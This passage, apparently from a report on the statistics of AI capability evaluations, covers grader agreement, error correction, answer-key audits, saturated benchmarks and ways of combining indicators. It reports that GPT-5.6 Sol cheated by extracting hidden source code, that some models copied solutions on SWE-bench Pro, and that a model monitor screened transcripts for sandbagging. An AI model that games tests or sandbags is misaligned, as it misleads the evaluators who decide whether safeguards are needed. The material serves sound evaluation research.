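> ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance in graders' strictness + remaining noise)

If these three sources have standard deviations of 15, 5 and 10 points, the ICC is 225/350, or 0.64. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) follows a common convention in which values below 0.50 are poor, values up to 0.75 are moderate, values up to 0.90 are good, and higher values are excellent.

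### Correcting a success rate for grading errors

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. If evaluators know how often a grader recognises true successes (its sensitivity) and true failures (its specificity), they can estimate how far the errors have moved a model's success rate. The observed rate combines correctly marked successes with failures that the grader let through:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

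Solving for the true rate gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an observed success rate of 15% implies a true rate of (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 6%. Out of 800 answers, 50 would be true successes, and the grader would pass 45 of them. It would also pass 75 of the 750 failures, so most of the 120 apparent successes (15% of all answers) would be mistakes.

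A strict grader makes a model appear less capable than it is. If the grader recognises only 60% of successes but 99% of failures, a model with a true success rate of 20% will appear to succeed 12.8% of the time. With a cut-off of 15%, the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then passes successes and failures equally often and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable even when the sum is only close to 1. The formula can also give impossible answers. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, an observed rate of 8% would imply a true rate of −2.5%.

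Evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct grades they already know. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language models that grade other models. If the grader recognises 90% of about 216 true failures in the set, the 95% interval for its specificity, the share of all true failures it would recognise, is 86% to 94%. An observed pass rate of 15% would then be compatible with a true pass rate from about 1% to 11%, even if the other figures were exact.

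A calibration set built from one model's answers may also mislead evaluators about the next model, for example if the new model's wrong answers are more convincing. Evaluators can avoid this by having experts grade a sample of the new model's answers. If the usual grader passes 4 percentage points more of that sample than the experts do, the simplest adjustment is to subtract 4 points from the grader's overall pass rate.

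For biological weapons, the "correct" grades in a calibration set are expert opinions, so the correction estimates what those experts would have said, which may differ from what would have worked.

### Published agreement figures

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how closely human graders agreed. Anthropic doesn't report this for the expert-graded biology trials or the red-teaming of Opus 4.6. In one trial, experts using the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for experts using the older Opus 4.5. Readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the grading, and the two groups also had different amounts of time. The verdict is less uncertain, because Anthropic's cut-off was 1.8 errors and graders would have had to wrongly count nearly three-quarters of the errors to change it.

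The trial with molecular biologists is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that experts did not "broadly" judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so one or two graders may have thought a plan would work.

Academic researchers have published more. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts grade models' responses to chemical and biological requests. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) covers web attacks, and *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) covers answers about software security. Two other studies had experts grade difficult medical material. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) covers tools for medical research agents, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) covers mental-health advice.

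| Material | Graders | Kappa | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to chemical and biological misuse | Three experts | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Harmfulness of chemical and biological answers | Three experts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Web attacks | A fourth expert rechecking earlier grades | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Software-security answers | Two of the researchers | 0.41 and 0.42 | Not given |
| Tools for medical research agents | Two experts | 0.27 | 0.30 |
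| Mental-health advice | Three experts | Not given | 0.27 |

The figures range so widely that a developer can't assume its own experts agreed. The two medical experts gave the same rating to only 37% of the tools. In the mental-health study, the experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different material and scales.

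Graders can reach opposite verdicts even when their ICC is good. In Jin and colleagues' study, three experts rated the harmfulness of answers, and their average scores were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100. If the cut-off had been 40, two of them would have put the average answer above it and the third below.

### Checking model graders against experts

Developers increasingly use language models as graders because they are cheap and fast. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* found preliminary signs that a model could grade biology answers as well as experts, but the answers came from older models such as GPT-4. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 between three model graders and the consensus of human experts, with a range of 0.34 to 1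 on individual criteria.

A model grader can rank answers in much the same order as experts but give them different scores. Jin and colleagues' grader scored resistance to misuse 24 points higher than the experts did, which made models look safer, and the harmfulness of answers 18 points higher, which made models look more dangerous. Applying a cut-off based on expert scores to the grader's scores would therefore cause missed crossings on the first measure and false alarms on the second. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this, because the gap varied. On resistance, it was 17 points for responses the grader labelled safe and 40 for those it labelled unsafe.

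Evaluators also need to check the answers that a model grader does not flag. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for sandbagging in 1,000 test transcripts, and researchers then reviewed those with suspicious scores. That review could reveal the grader's false alarms but not its misses. If researchers had also read a random 300 of the remaining transcripts and found no sandbagging, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the remaining transcripts contained sandbagging a human reader could recognise. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's admission that subtle sandbagging could easily escape this kind of test.

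### Sixteen employees and the AI research threshold

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the cut-offs on most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

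Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers because some of their other responses seemed inconsistent. It reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In May 2026 METR criticised this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February report. METR objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" although that person had never directly answered the question. It also warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

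Following up only the higher answers would bias the result even without pressure. If some employees misread the question as easier than it was, others may have misread it as harder, but nobody followed up with the eleven who had answered "unlikely". Anthropic could have contacted all 16, or a random sample from both groups.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers too. Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that employees could judge accurately how AI affects their work.

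METR's most important criticism concerns the answer options. The lowest, "unlikely", meant a probability below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. A 50% cut-off suits a developer that considers the two errors equally bad. With a loss ratio of 10, the cut-off is about 9%, and 16 answers of "below 50%" don't show which side of it the employees were on. The original answers are more informative, because if the five higher ones each meant at least 50%, the average was at least 16%, which is above the cut-off.

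METR recommends letting employees enter any percentage, or adding an option such as "below 1%". It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and details of how long each person had used the model. Even if all 16 respondents truly agreed, up to 17% of similar employees could still disagree. More responses would reduce that uncertainty, but would not correct for optimism or pessimism shared by the whole staff.

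### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Graders can agree about what happened in a test and still get very different results if they disagree about how to count it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

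| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each interval reflects uncertainty under one rule but not the choice between rules, so a reader who saw only the first row could not tell how much the estimate depends on that choice.

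Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the threshold concerns honest work, since an employer couldn't use code that only passes the tests by cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids having to decide whether it could, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success would overstate research ability, though for a cyberattack threshold, breaking into the test environment might be the capability of concern.

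Evaluators could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. If they don't have time, they should publish the results under all three rules and check whether the verdict changes. METR published all three results but considered none of them robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

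### Reducing disagreement without hiding it

A written rubric replaces "would this plan work?" with narrower questions about each step. Graders should practise on the same examples before they start, and *MedSkillAudit* links its low agreement partly to the lack of such practice. Even with rubrics, the researchers who graded the software-security answers reached a kappa of only about 0.4. A rubric can also lead graders to agree on details that have little to do with whether a plan would work.

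Blinding prevents graders' expectations from influencing their scores. The experts in Jin and colleagues' study did not know which model had written a response or what score the model grader had given it. Developers could also avoid telling graders which score would trigger stronger safeguards.

Averaging the scores of several independent graders reduces random disagreement. The reliability of an average of *k* graders is

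> *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

If one grader's scores have an ICC of 0.27, as in the mental-health study, the average of eight or nine graders' scores would have an ICC of about 0.75. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), on simulated counselling, estimates an ICC of 0.20 for one expert and 0.79 for the average of a panel. Averaging is less useful when experts disagree for a reason, as in the mental-health study, where they followed different clinical approaches. An average of their scores might represent a view that none of them held.

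Another expert can settle the remaining disagreements, but the evaluators should first record the original scores. In the web-attack study, agreement reached 0.93 to 0.97 while the experts were reconciling their grades. The researchers took this only as a sign that the experts had converged, and based their reliability claim on the fourth expert, who independently rechecked all 200 entries. Developers should likewise publish how closely graders agreed before any discussion, along with the range of scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks them to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

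### How much a dissenting minority should count

Suppose nine experts put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 0.5%, and a tenth puts it at 30%. A majority vote would clear the model. The average probability is about 3.5%, so a developer with a loss ratio of 10 would clear it too, but one with a loss ratio of 100 (a cut-off of 1%) would apply safeguards because of the tenth expert's estimate.

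The dissenter therefore already has more influence when missed crossings would do more harm. If the developer also gave the most worried expert extra weight because of that harm, it would count the harm twice. Acting whenever any expert objects would be simpler, but it would cause many false alarms. If ten experts each wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, independently of one another, at least one would object to about 40% of them. This rule would also give developers a reason to choose small panels of people who rarely object.

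Another common way to combine the opinions, averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds, gives a lone dissenter less influence. In this example it produces a probability of about 0.8%, just below the 1% cut-off. Because the method can change the result, the developer should choose one before seeing the experts' answers.

A dissenter's answer deserves extra weight if they know something the other graders don't. An expert who has watched the model solve a step that the others consider impossible should show them the evidence, and they should then revise their estimates. Dissent can also reflect differences between jobs. Anthropic expected a model above its AI research threshold to draw many positive answers across most or all research areas, so two employees who thought the model being assessed could already replace a junior colleague might have been right about their own areas even if the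 model hadn't crossed the threshold. A developer can find out why graders disagree only if it asks dissenters for their reasons and keeps their original answers.

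## Test size, wrong answer keys and ceilings

A test with an answer key avoids disagreements between graders, and evaluators can run it on every new model. But the test may have too few questions, its key may contain wrong answers, and a strong model may get nearly every question right.

### The smallest difference a test can resolve

If the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of a score is

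> √[score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions]

This is largest at a score of 50%:

| Questions | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval | How far below a 50% cut-off a model must be for an 80% chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 31 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 14 points | 18 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4 points | 6 points |

The last column assumes that evaluators clear a model only if its score is so low that a model exactly at the cut-off would score that low or lower at most 5% of the time. On a ten-question test, they would clear a model only if it got at most one answer right, so only a model with a true accuracy of about 8% or less would have a good chance of being cleared.

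Much of the current advice on error bars goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, asks evaluators to report the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and to calculate beforehand what difference a test could detect. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That example ignores the randomness in a model's answers, and including the amount he assumes elsewhere raises the number to about 3,900 if models answer each question once.

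Specialised tests are usually much smaller, because experts have to write and check every question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the normal approximation behind Miller's intervals fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers nine of ten questions correctly, the usual formula gives an interval from 71% to 109%. If it answers all ten correctly, the interval has zero width. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

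Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula whose limits always stay between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval is 60% to 98% for nine correct answers out of ten, and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for 2 of the 10 pathogens in Anthropic's DNA-screening test. If those ten represent a wider class of pathogens, the Wilson interval for its success rate on that class is 6% to 51%.

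The number of questions overstates a test's size if many of them share a source. Qiu (2026) used school mathematics problems generated from templates in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, compared with 9.2 points when they came from only ten. By the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated attempts, those ten groups of ten carried about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. Software tasks from the same code repository resembled each other far less than mathematics problems from the same template.

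A virology test with ten questions on each of ten protocols could be like either case, and its developer can find out which from older models' results. On the software tasks, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict how much concentrating the test on a few repositories would widen the spread of scores. The predictions were usually within 3% for a typical new system.

### How wrong keys cap a score

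Suppose 10 of a test's 100 keys are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, so it only just reaches a 90% cut-off. With an eleventh wrong key, the cut-off is out of reach. In general,

> expected score = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong keys) + chance of matching a wrong key × share of wrong keys

If a tenth of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score about 86%, assuming it never matched a wrong key. A developer using a 90% cut-off would miss that the model had crossed the threshold, and adding more questions of the same quality wouldn't help.

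Cut-offs that require a perfect score are the most fragile. Anthropic's DNA-screening test required workable designs for all ten pathogens, so a grading error on one of them could have made it impossible for any model to pass. Even with no grading errors, a model that succeeds on 95% of such pathogens would succeed on all ten only about 60% of the time.

Wrong keys do less harm if the cut-off is based on the scores of experts who took the same test, because the errors lower those scores too. But the errors still shrink the measured gap between the experts and the model. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7, and detecting it takes about twice as many questions.

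### What the audits found

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks, each with automatic tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Three engineers had checked each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. Many of the tests required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked for.

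That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used release notes from its training data. A wrong key can therefore raise a model's score if the model has seen the expected answer.

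OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count. If 200 tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least 56 of them.

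Some of those passes may be undeserved because OpenAI also found automatic tests that accept incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It uses such tests in decisions under its safety framework, so the errors could affect whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold, as well as its leaderboard rank.

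Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer had similar trouble. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed much the same. Such errors can leave a ranking usable but still make a fixed cut-off unreliable, because a model might reach it only after the problems are corrected.

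Developers should audit a random sample of questions before they test a model, including questions that earlier models passed. Reviewers who check only failed questions will find correct answers that were marked wrong but miss wrong answers that were marked correct. Suppose reviewers find 10 wrong keys in a random sample of 100. The Wilson interval for the share of wrong keys is about 6% to 17%, so a model that answered every question correctly would be expected to score between about 83% and 94%. Errors on this scale would make a 90% cut-off hard to defend but would affect a 60% cut-off much less.

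### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when strong models score close to the highest attainable mark. It can then no longer rule out that these models have crossed a threshold, and it can show a crossing only if passing requires the capability the threshold describes. A biology quiz is much easier than making a weapon, so models above and below a weapons threshold could both score 95%, which makes the likelihood ratio of that score close to 1.

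Lab-Bench, a biology test published in July 2024, includes questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on them, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Companies had implicitly argued from low scores that their models were safe. The article points out that high scores remove this argument but don't prove that a model is dangerous.

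If a test is saturated, a developer that presumes the threshold has been crossed will keep its safeguards on, but one that presumes the opposite could go on releasing more capable models without ever getting a result that suggests they have crossed it.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, The Decoder reported. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. If a model solved four of five such tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate at that length would be 38% to 96%, too wide to show whether the rate is above half. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the part of METR's interval above 30 hours is an extrapolation.

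The result is still useful for a threshold well within the test's range. A developer could reasonably treat Mythos Preview as above a threshold of eight hours, but would have little basis for deciding whether it is above or below one of 20 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding hard tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

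### Choosing questions near the threshold

Item response theory, developed for school and university examinations, describes how ability and difficulty together determine a score. In a common version,

> probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak candidates. If a candidate's ability equals the question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Analysts estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which candidates answered which questions correctly. The time-horizon curve that Kwa and colleagues fit has the same form, but it uses human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from answers.

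A question's information about a candidate's ability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. Questions that a model at the threshold would almost always get right therefore say little about which side of it a model is on:

| Chance that a model at the threshold answers correctly | Questions needed to match 50 ideal ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
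| 70% | 60 |
| 90% | 139 |
| 95% | 263 |
| 99% | 1,263 |

The same numbers apply to questions that are too hard, where the chances of a correct answer are 30%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The best test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore consists mostly of questions that a model at the threshold would have about a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Failures on easy questions can distort the estimate. Opus 4.6 failed a few of METR's very short tasks. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The accidental failures had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. Using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each model.

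Evaluators need to know where the threshold lies on the test's scale to choose questions of the right difficulty. They can estimate this from the results of human experts and older models, but older models solve too few of the hardest questions for evaluators to measure how difficult those questions are.

The theory also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done unusually well on a few of those tasks, which involved optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. A model could likewise reach the threshold on one kind of task and stay well below it on another, so evaluators should report results for each kind separately where they have enough questions.

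### Harder tests and early warning

A test made up only of hard questions would give less warning as models approach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 16-hour time horizon, horizons double every four months, and *β* in METR's curve is 1. A developer would see these average scores:

| Months before the crossing | Time horizon | Score on 2-hour tasks | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
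| 16 | 1 hour | 33% | 6% |
| 12 | 2 hours | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 80% | 33% |
| 0 | 16 hours | 89% | 50% |

Between 16 and 12 months before the crossing, the score on the short tasks rises by 17 points. Over the same period, a model tested on 50 long tasks would go from about three successes to about six, which could easily be chance. In the last four months the long tasks become more useful, because the score on them rises by 17 points while the score on the short ones rises by 9. If ability grew in jumps instead of smoothly, scores on a test with only hard tasks might barely change until a model had crossed the threshold.

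Hard tasks are also expensive, and their difficulty is often a guess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave room for stronger models to score higher, but they bring back the disagreements between graders that answer keys were meant to avoid.

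A mixed test seems best, with enough easier questions to show progress and most of the effort spent on questions near the threshold. The developer should decide in advance what it will do if a model passes the easier questions, such as run the hard ones before release. Otherwise, it could respond to each pass by calling the test too easy and replacing it, and never conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

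## Combining many indicators without drowning in false alarms

Developers rarely base a verdict on one test. Anthropic, for example, ran about ten kinds of evaluation on Claude Opus 4. Even if each indicator has only a small chance of a false alarm, a developer that uses enough indicators will probably get at least one false alarm. With twenty independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a model below the threshold has a 64% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

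### Correlated indicators and repeated checkpoints

Real indicators are seldom independent. Two biology quizzes test much of the same knowledge through the same scaffold, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of the twenty indicators follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation, the chance of a false alarm falls as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one false alarm |
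|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

But correlated errors mean the developer learns less from the indicators, because they tend to miss the same crossings. At a correlation of 1, the twenty indicators are equivalent to a single test.

Developers also test successive checkpoints of the same model. Suppose they test twelve checkpoints, all below the threshold, using a single indicator with a 5% false alarm rate. If the indicator's errors are independent across checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the error comes from the questions, the chance stays nearer 5%, but a false alarm will recur at every checkpoint and look like confirmation.

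Repeated testing can also hide a crossing. If a developer runs a test with 80% sensitivity on five nearly identical checkpoints above the threshold and relies on the most reassuring result, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one "not crossed" result. The anytime-valid methods for a single indicator don't solve this, because they assume a fixed capability, and a model in training is usually improving. The prior probability of a crossing rises as the model improves, so a late alarm is more likely to be real than an early one.

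### Three corrections and their price

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each indicator. Statisticians express that evidence as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is below the threshold. Suppose the five smallest of twenty p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The standard corrections flag different numbers of indicators:

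| Method | Rule | What it limits | Indicators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flag every p-value up to 0.05 | False alarms on each indicator | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value up to 0.05/20, or 0.0025 | Chance of any false alarm | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large | Chance of any false alarm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, and flag the *k* smallest | Expected share of false alarms among flagged indicators | 4 |

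Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. But if one flagged indicator is enough to declare a crossing, the two lead to the same verdict, because both compare the smallest p-value with the same cutoff. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which needs independent indicators or certain kinds of positive correlation, suits a developer choosing which results to follow up. It allows some false flags, which is fine if the next step is another test but less so if it is an expensive security programme.

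Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences are statistically significant, even on a large test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compares nine language models on 14,042 general-knowledge questions, which gives 36 pairs of models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant at the 5% level before Holm's correction but not after it.

Correcting for multiple indicators makes each one less sensitive. Suppose an indicator separates models above and below the threshold by two standard deviations. With a 5% false alarm rate, it detects about 64% of crossings. Bonferroni's correction for twenty indicators lowers that rate to 0.25%, and sensitivity falls to 21%. Restoring it to 64% would take about 2.5 times as much data on every indicator, assuming that more data reduces all of the scatter. Allowing for correlation helps only a little. If the errors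 have a correlation of 0.5, each indicator can have a false alarm rate of about 0.4%, which raises sensitivity to 26%.

This loss matters more when a crossing would affect fewer indicators. If a crossing raised the scores on all twenty independent indicators, at least one would still pass the stricter cut-off 99% of the time. If it raised the score on only one, the developer would declare a crossing about 25% of the time, and some of those alarms would come from the other nineteen indicators.

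Correcting for multiple comparisons across different thresholds seems a mistake, because a developer that added ten cybersecurity tests would become less likely to notice a biological danger. It makes more sense to correct among the indicators for one threshold.

A developer that uses the loss-ratio rule needs no correction for the number of indicators, provided it counts the negative results as well as the alarms. Suppose a crossing would show on only one of the twenty indicators, and nobody knows which. One alarm and nineteen negative results then have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so they are no evidence either way, because chance alone produces one alarm on average. Two alarms and eighteen negative results have a ratio of only 1.6.

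### When every indicator must rule out a crossing

If the developer presumes that a model has crossed the threshold and clears it only when all twenty indicators rule out a crossing, it does not need to correct for the number of indicators. Suppose each indicator has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a crossing. A model that is above the threshold on even one indicator can be cleared only if that indicator is wrong, so the chance of a missed crossing is at most 5%.

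Requiring a model to clear every indicator makes safe models more likely to fail. If each of twenty independent indicators has 90% power to clear a model that is safely below the threshold, the model clears all twenty only about 12% of the time. If the indicators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it clears all twenty about 48% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% with independent indicators would require about 98.9% power on each, which takes roughly 1.8 times as much data. A developer could also drop weak indicators, but it should do so before seeing the results.

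The developer needs a correction again if it gives a separate verdict on each of twenty capabilities and wants every clearance to be right. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include Bonferroni's correction and a less strict one, named after Simes, for evaluating several capabilities at once. Under Bonferroni's, the developer needs 57 straight failures on each capability to exclude a 10% success rate, compared with 29 if it evaluates only one capability.

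### Rules between the extremes

Requiring some minimum number of alarms is a compromise. The table applies this rule to five independent copies of the earlier screening test (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), with a prior of 10%. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Alarms needed to declare a crossing | False alarms | Missed crossings | Expected loss, loss ratio 10 | Expected loss, loss ratio 100 |
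|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% | 0.26 | 2.63 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 0.67 | 6.72 |

The best rule requires three of five positive tests at a loss ratio of 10, and two of five at a loss ratio of 100. Requiring only one positive test, or all five, does badly. These figures overstate how well every rule performs because they assume that the tests' errors are independent. If a model above the threshold had a 10% chance of performing like a safe one on all five tests, perhaps because of poor elicitation, the three-of-five rule would miss 15% of crossings instead of 6%.

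Counting alarms gives a five-minute quiz the same weight as an eight-week laboratory trial. A weighted score gives better indicators more weight, ideally by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. If a positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 20 and a positive quiz has a ratio of 1.5, three independent positive quizzes have a combined ratio of 3.4, so they count for less than the trial.

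A weighted score also uses how far each result is from its cut-off. For *n* equally good indicators with a correlation of *ρ*, the separation between models above and below the threshold becomes

> combined *d′* = *d′* × √[*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)]

If each indicator has a *d′* of 2 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five indicators raises sensitivity from 64% to 83% at the same 5% false alarm rate. Averaging twenty raises it only to 87%. After the first few indicators, adding a different kind of evidence helps much more than adding another similar test, such as another biology quiz.

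However, averaging can hide a single alarming result. If the crossing would show on only one of twenty independent indicators, the average detects it 12% of the time, about half as often as the Bonferroni rule.

The right rule for combining indicators depends on what they measure. If they are noisy measurements of the same ability, the developer should average them. If each covers a different route to the same harm, one strong alarm should be enough to count as a crossing. If each covers a step that an attacker cannot skip, a crossing requires alarms on all of them, but an untested step should not count as one the model failed.

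In Anthropic's automated tests on known weapons, Mythos 5 beat two of the four reference scores. It would therefore have counted as crossing the threshold under a rule that requires beating any one score, but not under a rule that requires beating all four.

### A cheap screen followed by a costly test

A developer can also use a cheap test to decide which checkpoints need an expensive one. Suppose the developer screens 2,000 checkpoints, of which 200 are above the threshold. The screen has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it flags 190 of the 200 and 360 of the other 1,800. Only these 550 go on to the confirmatory test, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the two tests err independently, the second flags 171 of the 190 true positives and 18 of the 360 false positives.

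| Policy | Missed crossings | False alarms | Costly tests run | Loss, loss ratio 10 | Loss, loss ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 10 | 360 | 0 | 460 | 1,360 |
| Costly test on every checkpoint | 20 | 90 | 2,000 | 290 | 2,090 |
| Screen, then costly test | 29 | 18 | 550 | 308 | 2,918 |

At a loss ratio of 10, the two-stage policy is almost as good as running the costly test on every checkpoint and requires 1,450 fewer of those tests. About 90% of the checkpoints it finally flags are above the threshold, compared with 35% of those flagged by the screen alone.

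At a loss ratio of 100, the same policy is the worst of the three. A checkpoint that the screen flags and the costly test clears still has a 5% chance of being above the threshold, well over the 1% cut-off. The developer should therefore apply safeguards whatever the second test shows, which makes running that test unnecessary.

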